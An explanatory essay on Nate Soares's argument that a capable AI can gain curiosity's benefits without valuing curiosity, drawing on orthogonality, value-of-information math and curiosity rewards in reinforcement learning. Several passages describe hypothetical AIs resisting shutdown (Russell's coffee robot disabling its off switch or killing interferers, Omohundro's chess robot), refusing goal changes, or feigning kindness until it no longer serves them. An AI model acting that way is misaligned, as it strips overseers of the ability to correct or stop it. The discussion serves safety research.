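# Nate Soares's argument that a mind needn't be curious to gain the benefits of curiosity

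## What Soares argued

Nate Soares argued that a capable AI must do many of the things that curiosity makes people do, but need not care about curiosity for its own sake. He was rejecting the common view that any machine able to learn about the world would have to be curious, as people are, and would therefore share at least one human value. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, made the argument in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a short post published on the forum LessWrong on June 2, 2023.

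Soares considered the point obvious in LessWrong circles, but he wrote it down because he kept meeting the opposite assumption among economists, longevity researchers, technologists and people on Twitter. By his account, they reason that a mind that isn't curious can't learn, so an AI that learns must be curious "just like us". They often also hope that a curious AI would keep humans around to study, which Soares addressed only in a footnote. The assumption matters even without that hope, because if the ability to learn brought a love of learning with it, there would be a limit to how alien a very capable machine's goals could be.

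### Two kinds of value and two theses

An agent's terminal values are the things it wants for their own sake. Something has instrumental value for the agent if it helps bring those things about. Most parents want their children to be happy for no further reason, so their children's happiness is a terminal value for them. Filing a tax return has only instrumental value for almost everyone, because people do it to stay out of trouble. One thing can have both kinds of value, as knowledge does for many people, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse in the case of curiosity.

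*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), sets out the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal values. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work) whose only terminal value is calculating the decimals of pi. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so whether such a life would be wise is a separate question. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

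Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal values will pursue many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008). His standard example, which he used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

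Bostrom named the thesis and added knowledge to the list of means. He argued that many kinds of agents will want many kinds of information, because better information leads to better decisions. But an agent has no general reason to seek knowledge that is useless to it, and where acquiring knowledge takes time or effort, it may prefer to have less. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

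Omohundro's word "drives" can mislead here, because he meant tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom objected that the word suggests a felt tug that people sometimes resist by willpower, and pointed out that nobody speaks of a "drive" to file a tax return. A curiosity drive in the ordinary sense is such a tug, a built-in or learned push to investigate that works without calculating whether investigating will be useful.

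### From curious behaviour to a love of curiosity

Soares traces the mistake to three meanings of the word "curiosity". It can mean something humans value for itself, as one part of what he calls "Fun", LessWrong shorthand for the things that make a life worth living. It can mean an evolved drive through which natural selection produced certain useful behaviour in humans. Or it can mean the behaviour of noticing surprises, investigating and experimenting, whatever the motive.

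In people, investigative behaviour, the drive to investigate and the love of curiosity usually occur together, but they can occur separately. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute, give the example of a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. The raccoon investigates, presumably because something drives it to, but endorsing curiosity and valuing insight as an end, as humans tend to, takes further mental machinery. An accountant who spends a dull afternoon tracking down a discrepancy in a client's books shows the behaviour with very little of either the drive or the love.

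The reasoning that Soares opposes runs as follows, with its steps written out:

1. An AI that achieves difficult goals will need a great deal of knowledge about the world.
2. To get that knowledge it must notice what surprises or confuses it, and attend to the surprise until it has an explanation it can use.
3. So a capable AI will show curious behaviour.
4. So a capable AI will value curiosity for its own sake, as humans do.
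5. So a capable AI will care about at least one part of Fun.

Soares grants the first three lines, qualified with "likely" and "probably", and line 5 follows easily enough from line 4. He calls the step from line 3 to line 4 invalid because it goes from needing the behaviour to having the terminal value. The first three lines concern what the AI does, and they can be true even if line 4, which concerns why it does it, is false. The AI might investigate purely as a means to something else.

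An extra premise would close the gap, such as that only a mind that loves discovery will ever look for anything. Without one, the argument offers a choice between delight in the unknown and total indifference to it, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a false dilemma. They say a mind could instead estimate how useful a piece of information would be and seek it when the estimate is high enough. The premise would also have to establish that a mind that seeks information must have a drive to do so, and that a mind with this drive must come to value discovery for its own sake. Humans evolved both the drive and the value, but a single case doesn't show that every capable mind must have them.

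One could weaken line 4 to say only that an AI would *probably* come to value curiosity, given how developers train such systems. That is a different argument, with a premise about training, and the charge of invalidity doesn't apply to it.

### Survival without a survival instinct

Soares introduces the pattern with another human trait, the survival instinct. People ask whether an AI won't have one, since caring about your own survival is practically what being alive means. He replies with computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (*Scientific American*, June 2016), Russell had explained that a robot whose sole task is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill people who might interfere. Russell stresses that this wish to survive is "not innate" and that nobody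 put it there, because it follows from the task.

In Soares's version, the robot considers a route that would take it into the road. It predicts that a truck would hit it and rejects the route because a wrecked robot can't deliver coffee. It does this without feeling fear or valuing its own existence. Soares thinks it "right and proper" to imagine an AI surviving, since anything that can reach long-term targets can probably avoid its own destruction. He considers imagining that the AI fears death to be the bad kind of anthropocentrism.

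On an ordinary street, a robot with a survival instinct and a robot with only a coffee errand would both keep out of the truck's way. Their behaviour would differ once survival stopped serving the errand. Bostrom observes that software agents able to copy themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, so long as something carries on with their goals. Russell proposes designing robots without the incentive to preserve themselves. A robot that aims to realise human values, but is unsure what they are, benefits from a working off switch because it understands that a human would press it to stop the robot from doing harm. A true survival instinct would persist when the goal changed. One reader who replied to Soares described the human condition by saying that he could accept death if it furthered his goals but would still, all else being equal, prefer not to die, a preference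 that an agent valuing survival only as a means would lack.

Survival is an easier case than curiosity, though. The robot needs one short argument to see that it must avoid the truck. The worth of a discovery is often impossible to see before someone has made it, and a mind that investigates only for gain needs some way to deal with that. The coffee robot example shows that useful behaviour can occur without the matching instinct, but not that calculation can replace instinct equally well in every case.

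### How much Soares claims

Soares asserts only that the inference fails. He addresses its conclusion, that an AI will care terminally about curiosity, only in a parenthesis, where he says he suspects it is false.

Soares allows that an AI might not reason its way to survival exactly as the coffee robot does. It might develop something vaguely like a human drive or instinct, and might have something like human emotions in it somewhere. But he cautions that these emotion-like processes might not connect to the AI's motives the way emotions connect to a person's, and adds that skill at predicting how people talk about their feelings would be no evidence that they did. In a second footnote, he answers readers who think it too anthropomorphic to say that a machine has any objective at all. He finds it hard to see how anything could achieve goals without in some very general sense trying to. He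 expects useful AIs to pursue goals, but doesn't particularly expect human-style feelings to be the mechanism.

By 2025 the suspicion had become a forecast by Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence would most probably replace curiosity with a purely instrumental calculation, though they add that "most likely" doesn't mean "guaranteed". They concede that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. They are more confident that AIs won't care about specifically human curiosity, which they regard as one quaint and inefficient method among many. The 2023 argument was not meant to support these claims about which minds will exist, so they need separate support.

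### The relation to orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis already implies that a superintelligence might not value curiosity. Bostrom put "scientific curiosity" first on his list of traits, stereotypically associated with human wisdom, that nobody should assume such a system will share. Soares adds a reply to one objection, arguing that a mind can gain the benefits of curiosity without being curious. Someone who doubts the thesis could grant that a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate pi is conceivable, but still insist that curiosity is special because high intelligence requires learning and learning requires curiosity. If that were right, intelligence and values could not vary independently, because every highly intelligent mind would have to value curiosity.

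Soares's argument doesn't address every objection to the orthogonality thesis. A philosopher might hold that a sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp moral facts and that grasping them would move it to act. That objection has nothing to do with curiosity, and Bostrom answers it separately. The thesis also doesn't predict which values a real system will have, since it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and values are possible.

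Instrumental convergence supports the premise of the people Soares is answering, that very different agents will tend to investigate the world. But they wrongly infer that agents who share this means will also share ends.

### Vengefulness and kindness

Commenters on the post soon applied similar reasoning to other traits. The pseudonymous writer Gwern discussed play and sleep in a reply he later published as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Another commenter proposed vengefulness, since a mind without the instincts that make humans vengeful might still find it useful to threaten and punish agents that respond to such treatment.

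Vengefulness is a harder case than curiosity. An experiment yields the same result whatever the experimenter's motive, but vengefulness is useful mostly because other agents hold back when they expect retaliation, and that expectation depends on what they believe about the motive. Suppose a thief gains 5 by robbing a victim, and that if the victim retaliates, the victim loses 3 and the thief loses 10. Once the theft has happened, a victim who only weighs consequences will let it go, since retaliating means losing another 3. The thief can foresee this, and steals. If the victim instead values retribution at more than 3, and the thief knows it, the thief expects to end up 5 worse off and doesn't steal, so the victim never has to retaliate.

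Here a mind may need the value itself, or something that works just like it. An agent can make its threats credible by adding to its goals a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and then showing its rivals the change. Omohundro credits this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman and lists it among the few exceptions to his rule that AIs will protect their goals from change. Bostrom makes the same point about promises. An agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a terminal value and let others verify that it has.

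This doesn't refute the pattern. If the victim expects to meet more thieves, and they are watching, it can benefit from striking back even if it doesn't value revenge. An agent might also bind itself through some outside mechanism. Even an agent that rewrites its goals need not feel anything like human rage. But the gap between behaviour and terminal value, which is wide for curiosity, is much narrower when others can inspect a mind and reward it for what they find.

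One commenter suggested that a mind could behave kindly without valuing kindness, and Soares had argued for much the same view eight months earlier in *Niceness is unnatural*. He begins with the evidence against him. Humans are good at detecting people who want to make deals but don't care about their partners, and such people do less well, so caring in a way that others can verify seems to be an advantage. Soares replies that partly adopting other people's values is only one way to win their trust. A mind could also win it through a record of honesty, by letting others read its thoughts, or by merging with its allies. He also points out that human kindness has many details, such as how long patience lasts and which sorts of cheating provoke a response. A mind that differed in those details might not be kind in any sense people would recognise.

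Soares's list of substitutes is persuasive, but he does not estimate how often training would produce one of them instead of real care. Having a substitute instead of the real thing matters far more for kindness than for curiosity. A chemist's results are just as useful if the chemist was bored throughout. People who depend on an AI that is kind only as a means are safe only as long as kindness serves its goals, and Bostrom warns that once such a system expects to do better without them, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

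## How a mind can investigate without valuing knowledge for itself

A mind that investigates only as a means to other goals needs some way to decide what is worth investigating. Decision theorists use the value of information, which is the expected payoff of learning something before choosing, minus the expected payoff of the best choice the agent could make now.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 60 for certain, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. Without more information, the agent should take A, because B is worth only 50 on average. Suppose a perfect test would reveal B's value. Half the time the agent will learn that B is worth 100 and take it, and half the time it will learn that B is worth 0 and take A. With the test, the agent gets 80 on average, which is 20 more than it would get without it, so it should run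 the test if it has to give up less than 20 to do so.

If A pays 100 instead, the test is worth nothing. The agent would learn just as much about B as before, but no result could make B better than A. An unreliable test can also be worthless. If A pays 60 again, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 10, but one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would raise B's expected payoff only to 60, the same as A's.

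The amount of information and its value are different things. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, remarked in 1966 that if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), which quotes the remark, uses the term "curiosity-driven" only for an agent that gathers information indiscriminately, and which could therefore spend its whole life on irrelevant facts.

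Suppose that a second agent also places a terminal value of c on knowing what B pays, whatever it does with the knowledge. It will pay up to 20 + c for the perfect test when A pays 60, and up to c when A pays 100. Let c be 8 and the test cost 5. When A pays 60, both agents buy the test, and an observer would see the same curious behaviour in each. When A pays 100, only the second agent buys it. The second agent is also the only buyer if A pays 60 and the test costs 25, because the test is then worth 20 to the first agent and 28 to the second.

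### When evidence is free

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that learning free evidence before a decision never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on a lot of evidence over one based on a little, if each is correct given its evidence.

The proof compares two quantities:

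- **Choosing now:** for each option, average its expected utility over the possible results of the test, then take the highest average.
- **Learning first:** for each possible result, take the expected utility of the best option given that result, then average these.

Learning first can't give a lower average payoff than choosing now, because an agent that sees the test result can match its option to it or keep its original choice. In the worked example, A averages 60 and B averages 50, so choosing now yields 60. The best payoffs after the two results are 100 and 60, so learning first yields an average of 80. The two strategies yield the same average only if one option would be best, or tied for best, after every result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician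 Janina Hosiasson.

Good's theorem, which supports seeking more information, holds only under strict conditions. Gathering the evidence must use no resources, including time. The agent must revise its probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Gathering the evidence must also leave the options unchanged. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would do well to refuse a free plot summary that names the villain. His other cases involve predictors who have already set the payoffs by guessing what the agent will do. The agent also needs precise probabilities. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible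 decision theories for such agents.

The proof holds whatever the agent wants. Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi has the same reason to accept free evidence as a scientist who loves discovery. But most investigation takes time or resources, so the agent has to judge whether the information is worth them.

### Paying for information nobody can use

People often behave more like the agent with the extra c. Experimenters measure this by offering information that can't improve any decision, as in the case where A pays 100, and seeing whether anyone will pay for it.

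Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, had 40 people repeatedly play a lottery with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. Before each result, players watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose a set whose majority colour revealed the outcome, or a similar-looking set that revealed nothing. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which came out of the winnings if the player won. The experimenters told players that their choice couldn't affect the lottery, so an agent that valued information only as a means to other goals would never have paid for it. Players still picked the informative set 44% of the time, and on average they sacrificed 2.87% of their available winnings to learn the outcome early.

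Subjects gave up more for information in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, a 2024 study of 565 people and four monkeys by Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues. People chose between pairs of gambles, each with four possible payouts. A gamble's colour told them whether they would find out which payout they had received. They chose the informative gamble 69% of the time, and would give up about 1 cent for the information, or 17% of the average expected reward. One monkey, playing a similar game for juice, gave up 16%. In an earlier study by researchers at the University of Rochester and Columbia University, monkeys accepted up to 25% less water to learn at once whether they had won.

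The subjects' reasons for paying are less clear. People in the study by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues would pay 1.06 cents for information about uncertain payouts, and 0.72 cents even when the payout was already certain. Some of them may have wanted confirmation that the money was coming. Bennett and colleagues explained their results with a model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty. It fitted 37 of the 40 players better than a model in which information had only instrumental value. But the researchers point out that a dislike of uncertainty and a desire for information predict the same choices.

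Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues report in *To know or not to know?* (2024) that pigeons and starlings prefer an informative option even when it is five times less profitable. The birds might simply be attracted to signals of good news. Or they might be following foraging habits that help in the wild, where an animal can usually act on what it learns, but not in a laboratory, where it can't. Mice seem to share monkeys' preference for information. In *Wouldn't you like to know?* (2026), Thau describes an experiment in which thirsty mice chose a port with informative smells 78% of the time, and still preferred it when it gave slightly less water.

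These experiments show that motive can measurably change behaviour, and that people's investigation doesn't depend on usefulness alone. They don't establish that a mind needs the extra c to learn, since the subjects earned less because of it.

### Exploring, then stopping

An agent that makes repeated choices faces the exploration–exploitation trade-off. It can try new options to learn how rewarding they are, or stick with the best it has found. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the textbook example of a row of levers that deliver rewards, with too little time to pull them all. The best strategy is roughly to try some levers, work out how much their rewards vary, and then pull one lever until time runs out.

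How much an agent should explore depends on how long it can use what it learns. Suppose a familiar lever always pays 6, while a new one pays either 10 every time or 0 every time, with equal chance. With one pull left, the agent should stay with the familiar lever, because the new one pays only 5 on average. With ten pulls left, it should try the new one. If that pays 10, the agent will collect 100, and if it pays 0, the agent can go back and collect 54 from the other nine pulls. The average is 77, compared with 60 for never trying. An agent that only maximises its total payoff will therefore try the new lever when many pulls remain but not when only one is left.

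Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice. Once further improvements had become negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

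The cheesecake example is meant to show that a mind can explore enormously without any lasting taste for novelty. Soares doesn't expect a real superintelligence to be obsessed with cheesecake. The cheesecake eater wouldn't have neglected technology, because it would have investigated anything with the slightest chance of helping while it was using up the first galaxy. It can then stop investigating only if its tastes stay fixed and its surroundings hold no more surprises that matter to cheesecake. A rival or a changing environment would give it reasons to keep looking, whereas a mind that valued discovery for itself would want to keep looking even without those reasons.

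### Discoveries nobody could have predicted

The obvious difficulty is that nobody can estimate beforehand how some discoveries will pay off. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a curious person who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there with no particular reason to think it important, and finds buried treasure. A machine that investigated only when it could foresee a benefit would have missed the treasure.

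Soares argues that evolution made people more curious about some things than others because those differences tended to be useful. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes people very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and waking up to find a hand still attached to its wrist doesn't make them curious at all. Another kind of mind could study past lucky discoveries and learn which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might then decide to investigate squawking every time and discoloured ground only when that takes little effort, and adjust this policy as results come in.

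Such a mind can decide to investigate without foreseeing any particular discovery. If one odd patch in 1,000 hides something worth 5,000, digging up an odd patch yields 5 on average. If digging uses resources worth 2 per patch, the mind should dig, even though it expects to find nothing in any given patch.

This answers the objection well for oddities that resemble earlier ones. It is less convincing for a discovery with no useful precedent, where an estimate of its value might be little better than a guess. But a curiosity drive doesn't provide foresight either, since natural selection shaped it using only the past. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while students are often bored by the real explanation, which is far more useful. A drive might still lead someone to a discovery that a mind cautiously calculating the value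 of investigation would miss. Such a mind can guard against this by setting aside some time for topics that look unimportant, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do so.

### Does a rule of thumb amount to a terminal value?

Even when an agent could in principle estimate the value of answering a question, it may be unable to calculate that value exactly. It would have to consider every possible answer and its best response to each. Each answer might also raise new questions, whose value depends on the questions after those, and the calculation itself takes time. Ajuwon and colleagues think curiosity is so useful partly because it gets animals to learn about their surroundings when they can't compute what the knowledge will be good for. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the tendency that cost their players money could be useful in a changing world. They add that no single strength of curiosity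 would suit every environment. Strong curiosity helps when exploring takes few resources and uncertainty is high, but it wastes effort when exploring takes many resources or there is little left to learn.

Human curiosity may be a shortcut of this kind. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey, 2017) proposes that people are curious about whatever will most improve their ability to respond well in future. Depending on the environment, that can be something completely new or something moderately complex.

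So real minds, however intelligent, will need rules of thumb. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that pure calculation is the most efficient way to gain the benefits of curiosity, if they mean calculating every case from scratch. But they allow for looser estimates based on generalisations about which kinds of information tend to be useful. They also accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop investigative instincts of its own.

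An agent can follow some rules of thumb for exploring without valuing knowledge for itself. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, a software agent usually takes the option that looks best but occasionally picks one at random. Gwern, replying to Soares's post, suggested a fleet of robots that explores even though each robot is the opposite of curious. Each robot commits to one hypothesis about the world and acts on it until it succeeds or is destroyed, and the outcome updates a model that the whole fleet shares.

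A rule such as "look into anything surprising if it takes less than a minute" is harder to classify, because an agent following it investigates without considering what the knowledge is for. One way to classify it is to see how the agent responds when the rule stops being useful. Suppose the agent notices that the patterns in television static always surprise it, but that it never learns anything useful from them. If it then ignores static, it was using the rule as a tool, but if it can't stop looking, it has something like a curiosity drive and would probably spend resources on useless tests too.

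Even a drive needn't be a terminal value. Someone who compulsively checks the news may want to be rid of the habit. An agent drawn to static could likewise welcome a repair, whereas an agent that valued such knowledge for its own sake would see the repair as a loss. For a simple mind that never examines its own habits, there may be no fact about what it values beyond how it behaves. But the need for shortcuts doesn't by itself show that a mind that behaves curiously values curiosity for its own sake.

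### Why a mind without curiosity wouldn't add it

A superintelligence that began without curiosity might be able to rewrite itself, so perhaps it would choose to become curious. It could understand how much people enjoy being curious.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone invites it to become a mind that pursues happiness. The AI correctly predicts that it would be happy after the change and would never want to go back. It also predicts that it would spend some of its resources on happiness, leaving fewer for cubes. It judges the offer by the goals it has now, so it declines. Most people would likewise refuse a pill from an alien that would make them care about titanium cubes above everything else, even though they would be grateful afterwards.

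Making itself curious wouldn't help the AI either, provided it already takes account of the less obvious benefits of information. Suppose the payoffs in the worked example are in cubes, and the AI is considering giving itself a c of 8. When A yields 60 and the test uses up 25, the altered AI would run the test and expect 55 cubes, while the unaltered one would take A and get 60. When A yields 100, the altered AI would give up as many as 8 cubes for information it couldn't use.

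Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a pill that makes people love opening car doors. People open car doors to get in and drive somewhere, so the pill wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries. It might make them worse, if they stood in the driveway opening and closing the door. Even an AI that pursued happiness would have no special reason to attach happiness to investigating. It could attach happiness to something it already liked, or make itself happy all the time.

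The exception is when the AI's estimates are poor. If it consistently undervalued tests by 8 and couldn't correct the error directly, a bonus of 8 for learning would get it more cubes. But the bonus would be a patch, and the AI would have reason to remove it once its estimates improved. The argument also doesn't apply to a mind that already loves discovery, because it would judge any proposed change partly by that love and so would have a reason to keep loving discovery.

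## Whether training would produce a curiosity drive anyway

The best objection in the comments on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* came from a reader who agreed that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked "how do you get there?" A mind that is still learning knows too little about the world to estimate well how useful new information would be. A curiosity drive gives it a reason to investigate in the meantime. The commenter therefore expected powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless developers made quite a big effort to leave them out.

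If training did produce a curiosity drive, that wouldn't make the inference Soares rejected valid, because the inference had no premise about training. It would give some reason to doubt his suspicion that real AIs won't care about curiosity for its own sake, although having such a drive isn't the same as loving discovery.

Gwern's reply, *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, treats curiosity as a skill that an AI will learn if and only if it raises reward. Curiosity helps only if the environment is unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that nothing learned is useful. The agent must also be able to remember and use what it learns, and must live long enough to benefit. Many AIs lack the limits that made curiosity so useful to animals. Robots can copy a trained mind into each new body, and they can learn from humans' mistakes, including those recorded in a vast stock of video. An AI that had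 learned when to explore might look curious to a casual observer while placing "zero intrinsic value on information".

One possible middle position is that a curiosity drive is essential early in training and dispensable later. People can work without curiosity when they have to, as an accountant might when going through a client's books. Anyone who holds this view has a reason to want the drive gone eventually, because an AI that wants both to help people and to gain knowledge for its own sake has two aims that can conflict. A medical AI might have to choose between treating a patient and leaving the disease untreated to learn how it develops.

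Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that AIs may acquire investigative drives, though not human ones. They therefore disagree with the commenter more about whether the drives will last than about whether they will appear.

### Two rewards for curiosity

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. If rewards are rare, an untrained program may never find one and so has nothing to learn from. Developers can help by adding an intrinsic reward, which the program gets for novelty, surprise or learning.

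A common version pays for prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and it earns more when the model does badly:

reward = −log₂(probability the model gave to what actually happened)

The agent gets a reward of 0 for an outcome to which the model assigned a probability of 1, and a reward of 4 for one to which the model assigned a probability of 1/16. As the model improves, familiar places give less reward, so the agent has a reason to go elsewhere.

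Anything random causes a problem for this reward. If a television jumps between 16 channels at random, no model can learn to predict the next channel, so the agent gets a reward of 4 every time and may stay and watch. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

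Schmidhuber also proposed paying for learning progress:

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Suppose that a new room surprises the agent by 4 on its first visit, then by 2, 1 and 0, as its model improves.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, reward for prediction error | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Room, reward for learning progress | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
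| Television, reward for prediction error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Television, reward for learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting with its second visit, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward by watching the television. But an agent rewarded for improving its predictions has no reason to watch, and it leaves the room once it has learned what is there.

Progress is harder to measure than surprise, and researchers have tried other remedies. One is to have the agent predict only the features of the world it can affect, but this fails if the agent can cause unpredictable events itself, for example by changing TV channels with a remote control. Another is to count how often the agent has been in each situation and reward it for reaching rare ones. That works in small worlds, but in large ones almost every situation is new.

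Neither formula accounts for usefulness. An agent would keep earning reward for memorising a long list of random but fixed numbers, even if the numbers were useless. Both rewards therefore encourage an agent to behave like the one in the previous section that placed an extra value c on knowing things.

### What a curiosity reward can do

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, rewarding them only for prediction error and never for the game score. One version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, though in some games the curious agent did worse than random play. Another agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The researchers suspect the agents did well because people design games so that playing well leads to new sights.

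The agents also learned to avoid dying, although their reward had no term for death. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it, so it earned them almost no reward. Like Russell's coffee robot, they stayed alive because doing so helped them get something else.

The best evidence for the commenter comes from an experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Most agents that also received a curiosity reward learned to reach it every time. When Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training.

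The maze shows that a beginner can need an extra incentive when rewards are rare. But the agents in the maze started out knowing nothing, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Language models still tend to explore too little. When developers train them on problems with checkable answers, the models often settle early on a narrow range of approaches. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried a curiosity reward on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, while training it to solve mathematics problems. The model earned a bonus for answers that it had itself considered unlikely:

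surprise = −(average log probability the model gave to each word or word fragment in its answer)

total reward = task reward + w × min(|task reward| / κ, α × surprise)

Here w is the weight of the bonus, α scales the surprise, and κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so that the model can't do well by writing strange but wrong answers. Unusual correct answers gain the most, and confident wrong answers lose the most.

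The researchers compared several schedules for w. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Curiosity bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant throughout training | 48.2 |
| Reduced in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Reduced along a smooth curve | 49.7 |
| Strong early on, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

This fits the middle position well. Curiosity helped most when the model had a lot of it early and none later, and a bonus that never shrank brought no gain on average. But the bonus was hardly essential. The task reward alone raised the model's score by 39 points, from 9.2, and the best bonus schedule added another 2.4.

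Researchers have kept looking for better versions. *Count Counts* (2025) reports significant improvements from rewarding lines of reasoning that a model has rarely produced, and *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty, measured by comparing numerical representations of sentences. So the commenter was right that developers would find such rewards attractive.

The resulting models don't necessarily have a curiosity drive. A reward makes some behaviours more likely, and the model may only have learned more varied ways of solving equations. Removing the bonus doesn't prove that any drive has gone either, since habits can outlast the reward that produced them. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy and variety, which don't show whether the model seeks out information it doesn't need.

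### Learning to explore without a curiosity reward

Gwern's position implies that an agent rewarded only for its task will learn to explore if the conditions are right. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested a similar list of conditions. They had a language model choose repeatedly among three levers with different chances of paying out, which changed every 30 rounds on average. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best lever, the model scored 0.70. Epsilon-greedy, which occasionally picks at random, scored 0.50. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each lever with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, scored 0.61.

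The model needed its memory, and its score fell to about zero when the researchers cut that memory to 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). The score also fell almost to zero when the chances changed every round, but that is weaker evidence because no amount of exploring could have helped. The third condition was that training should give the agent credit for rewards in later rounds. Surprisingly, the agent explored the levers without that credit. In a harder task, finding a path across a small grid with holes, the agent scored 0.67 with the credit and 0.41 without it.

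However, Rentschler and Roberts trained these agents on records of random actions, and began each test by filling the agent's memory with more random actions. These actions supplied the variety that might otherwise have come from a curiosity drive. Random actions easily supply variety with three levers, but in a maze like Burda's, random movement may never reach the goal. Even on the small grid, some agents never found the goal or wasted time walking into walls.

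*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) identifies a further difficulty. When exploring means giving up reward early on, agents trained to maximise their total reward can fail to ever learn to explore. The two levers from the previous section show how. Over ten pulls, trying the new lever and acting on the result averages 77, against 60 for never trying it. But an agent that tries the new lever once and then returns to the familiar one regardless averages only 59. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use its discoveries will therefore get less reward when it explores, and training will teach it to stop.

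Task reward alone is sometimes enough, especially where exploring is easy or the system can learn from others' behaviour. Where it isn't enough, a curiosity drive is one solution, but developers can also use random actions, human records or a temporary bonus for exploring.

### Would a drive last?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if training does produce a curiosity drive, an AI able to redesign itself might well replace it with calculation, because the drive would waste limited resources on things like useless puzzle games.

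Their forecast makes an exception for an AI that prefers to investigate in an emotional way. So whether the drive lasts depends on whether the AI has come to value discovery for its own sake, which neither the maze nor the mathematics experiment can show. The forecast also applies only to an AI that understands itself well enough to make the change. A less capable one would keep whatever drive its training had given it, unless its developers removed it.

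### The argument from selection

The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace argues in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong post, that what begins as a means will tend to become an end. The post draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that intelligence tends towards more intelligence. Lumpenspace grants that very strange minds are possible, that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, and that an AI can show curious behaviour without valuing curiosity for its own sake. Lumpenspace's claim is about which minds will survive competition.

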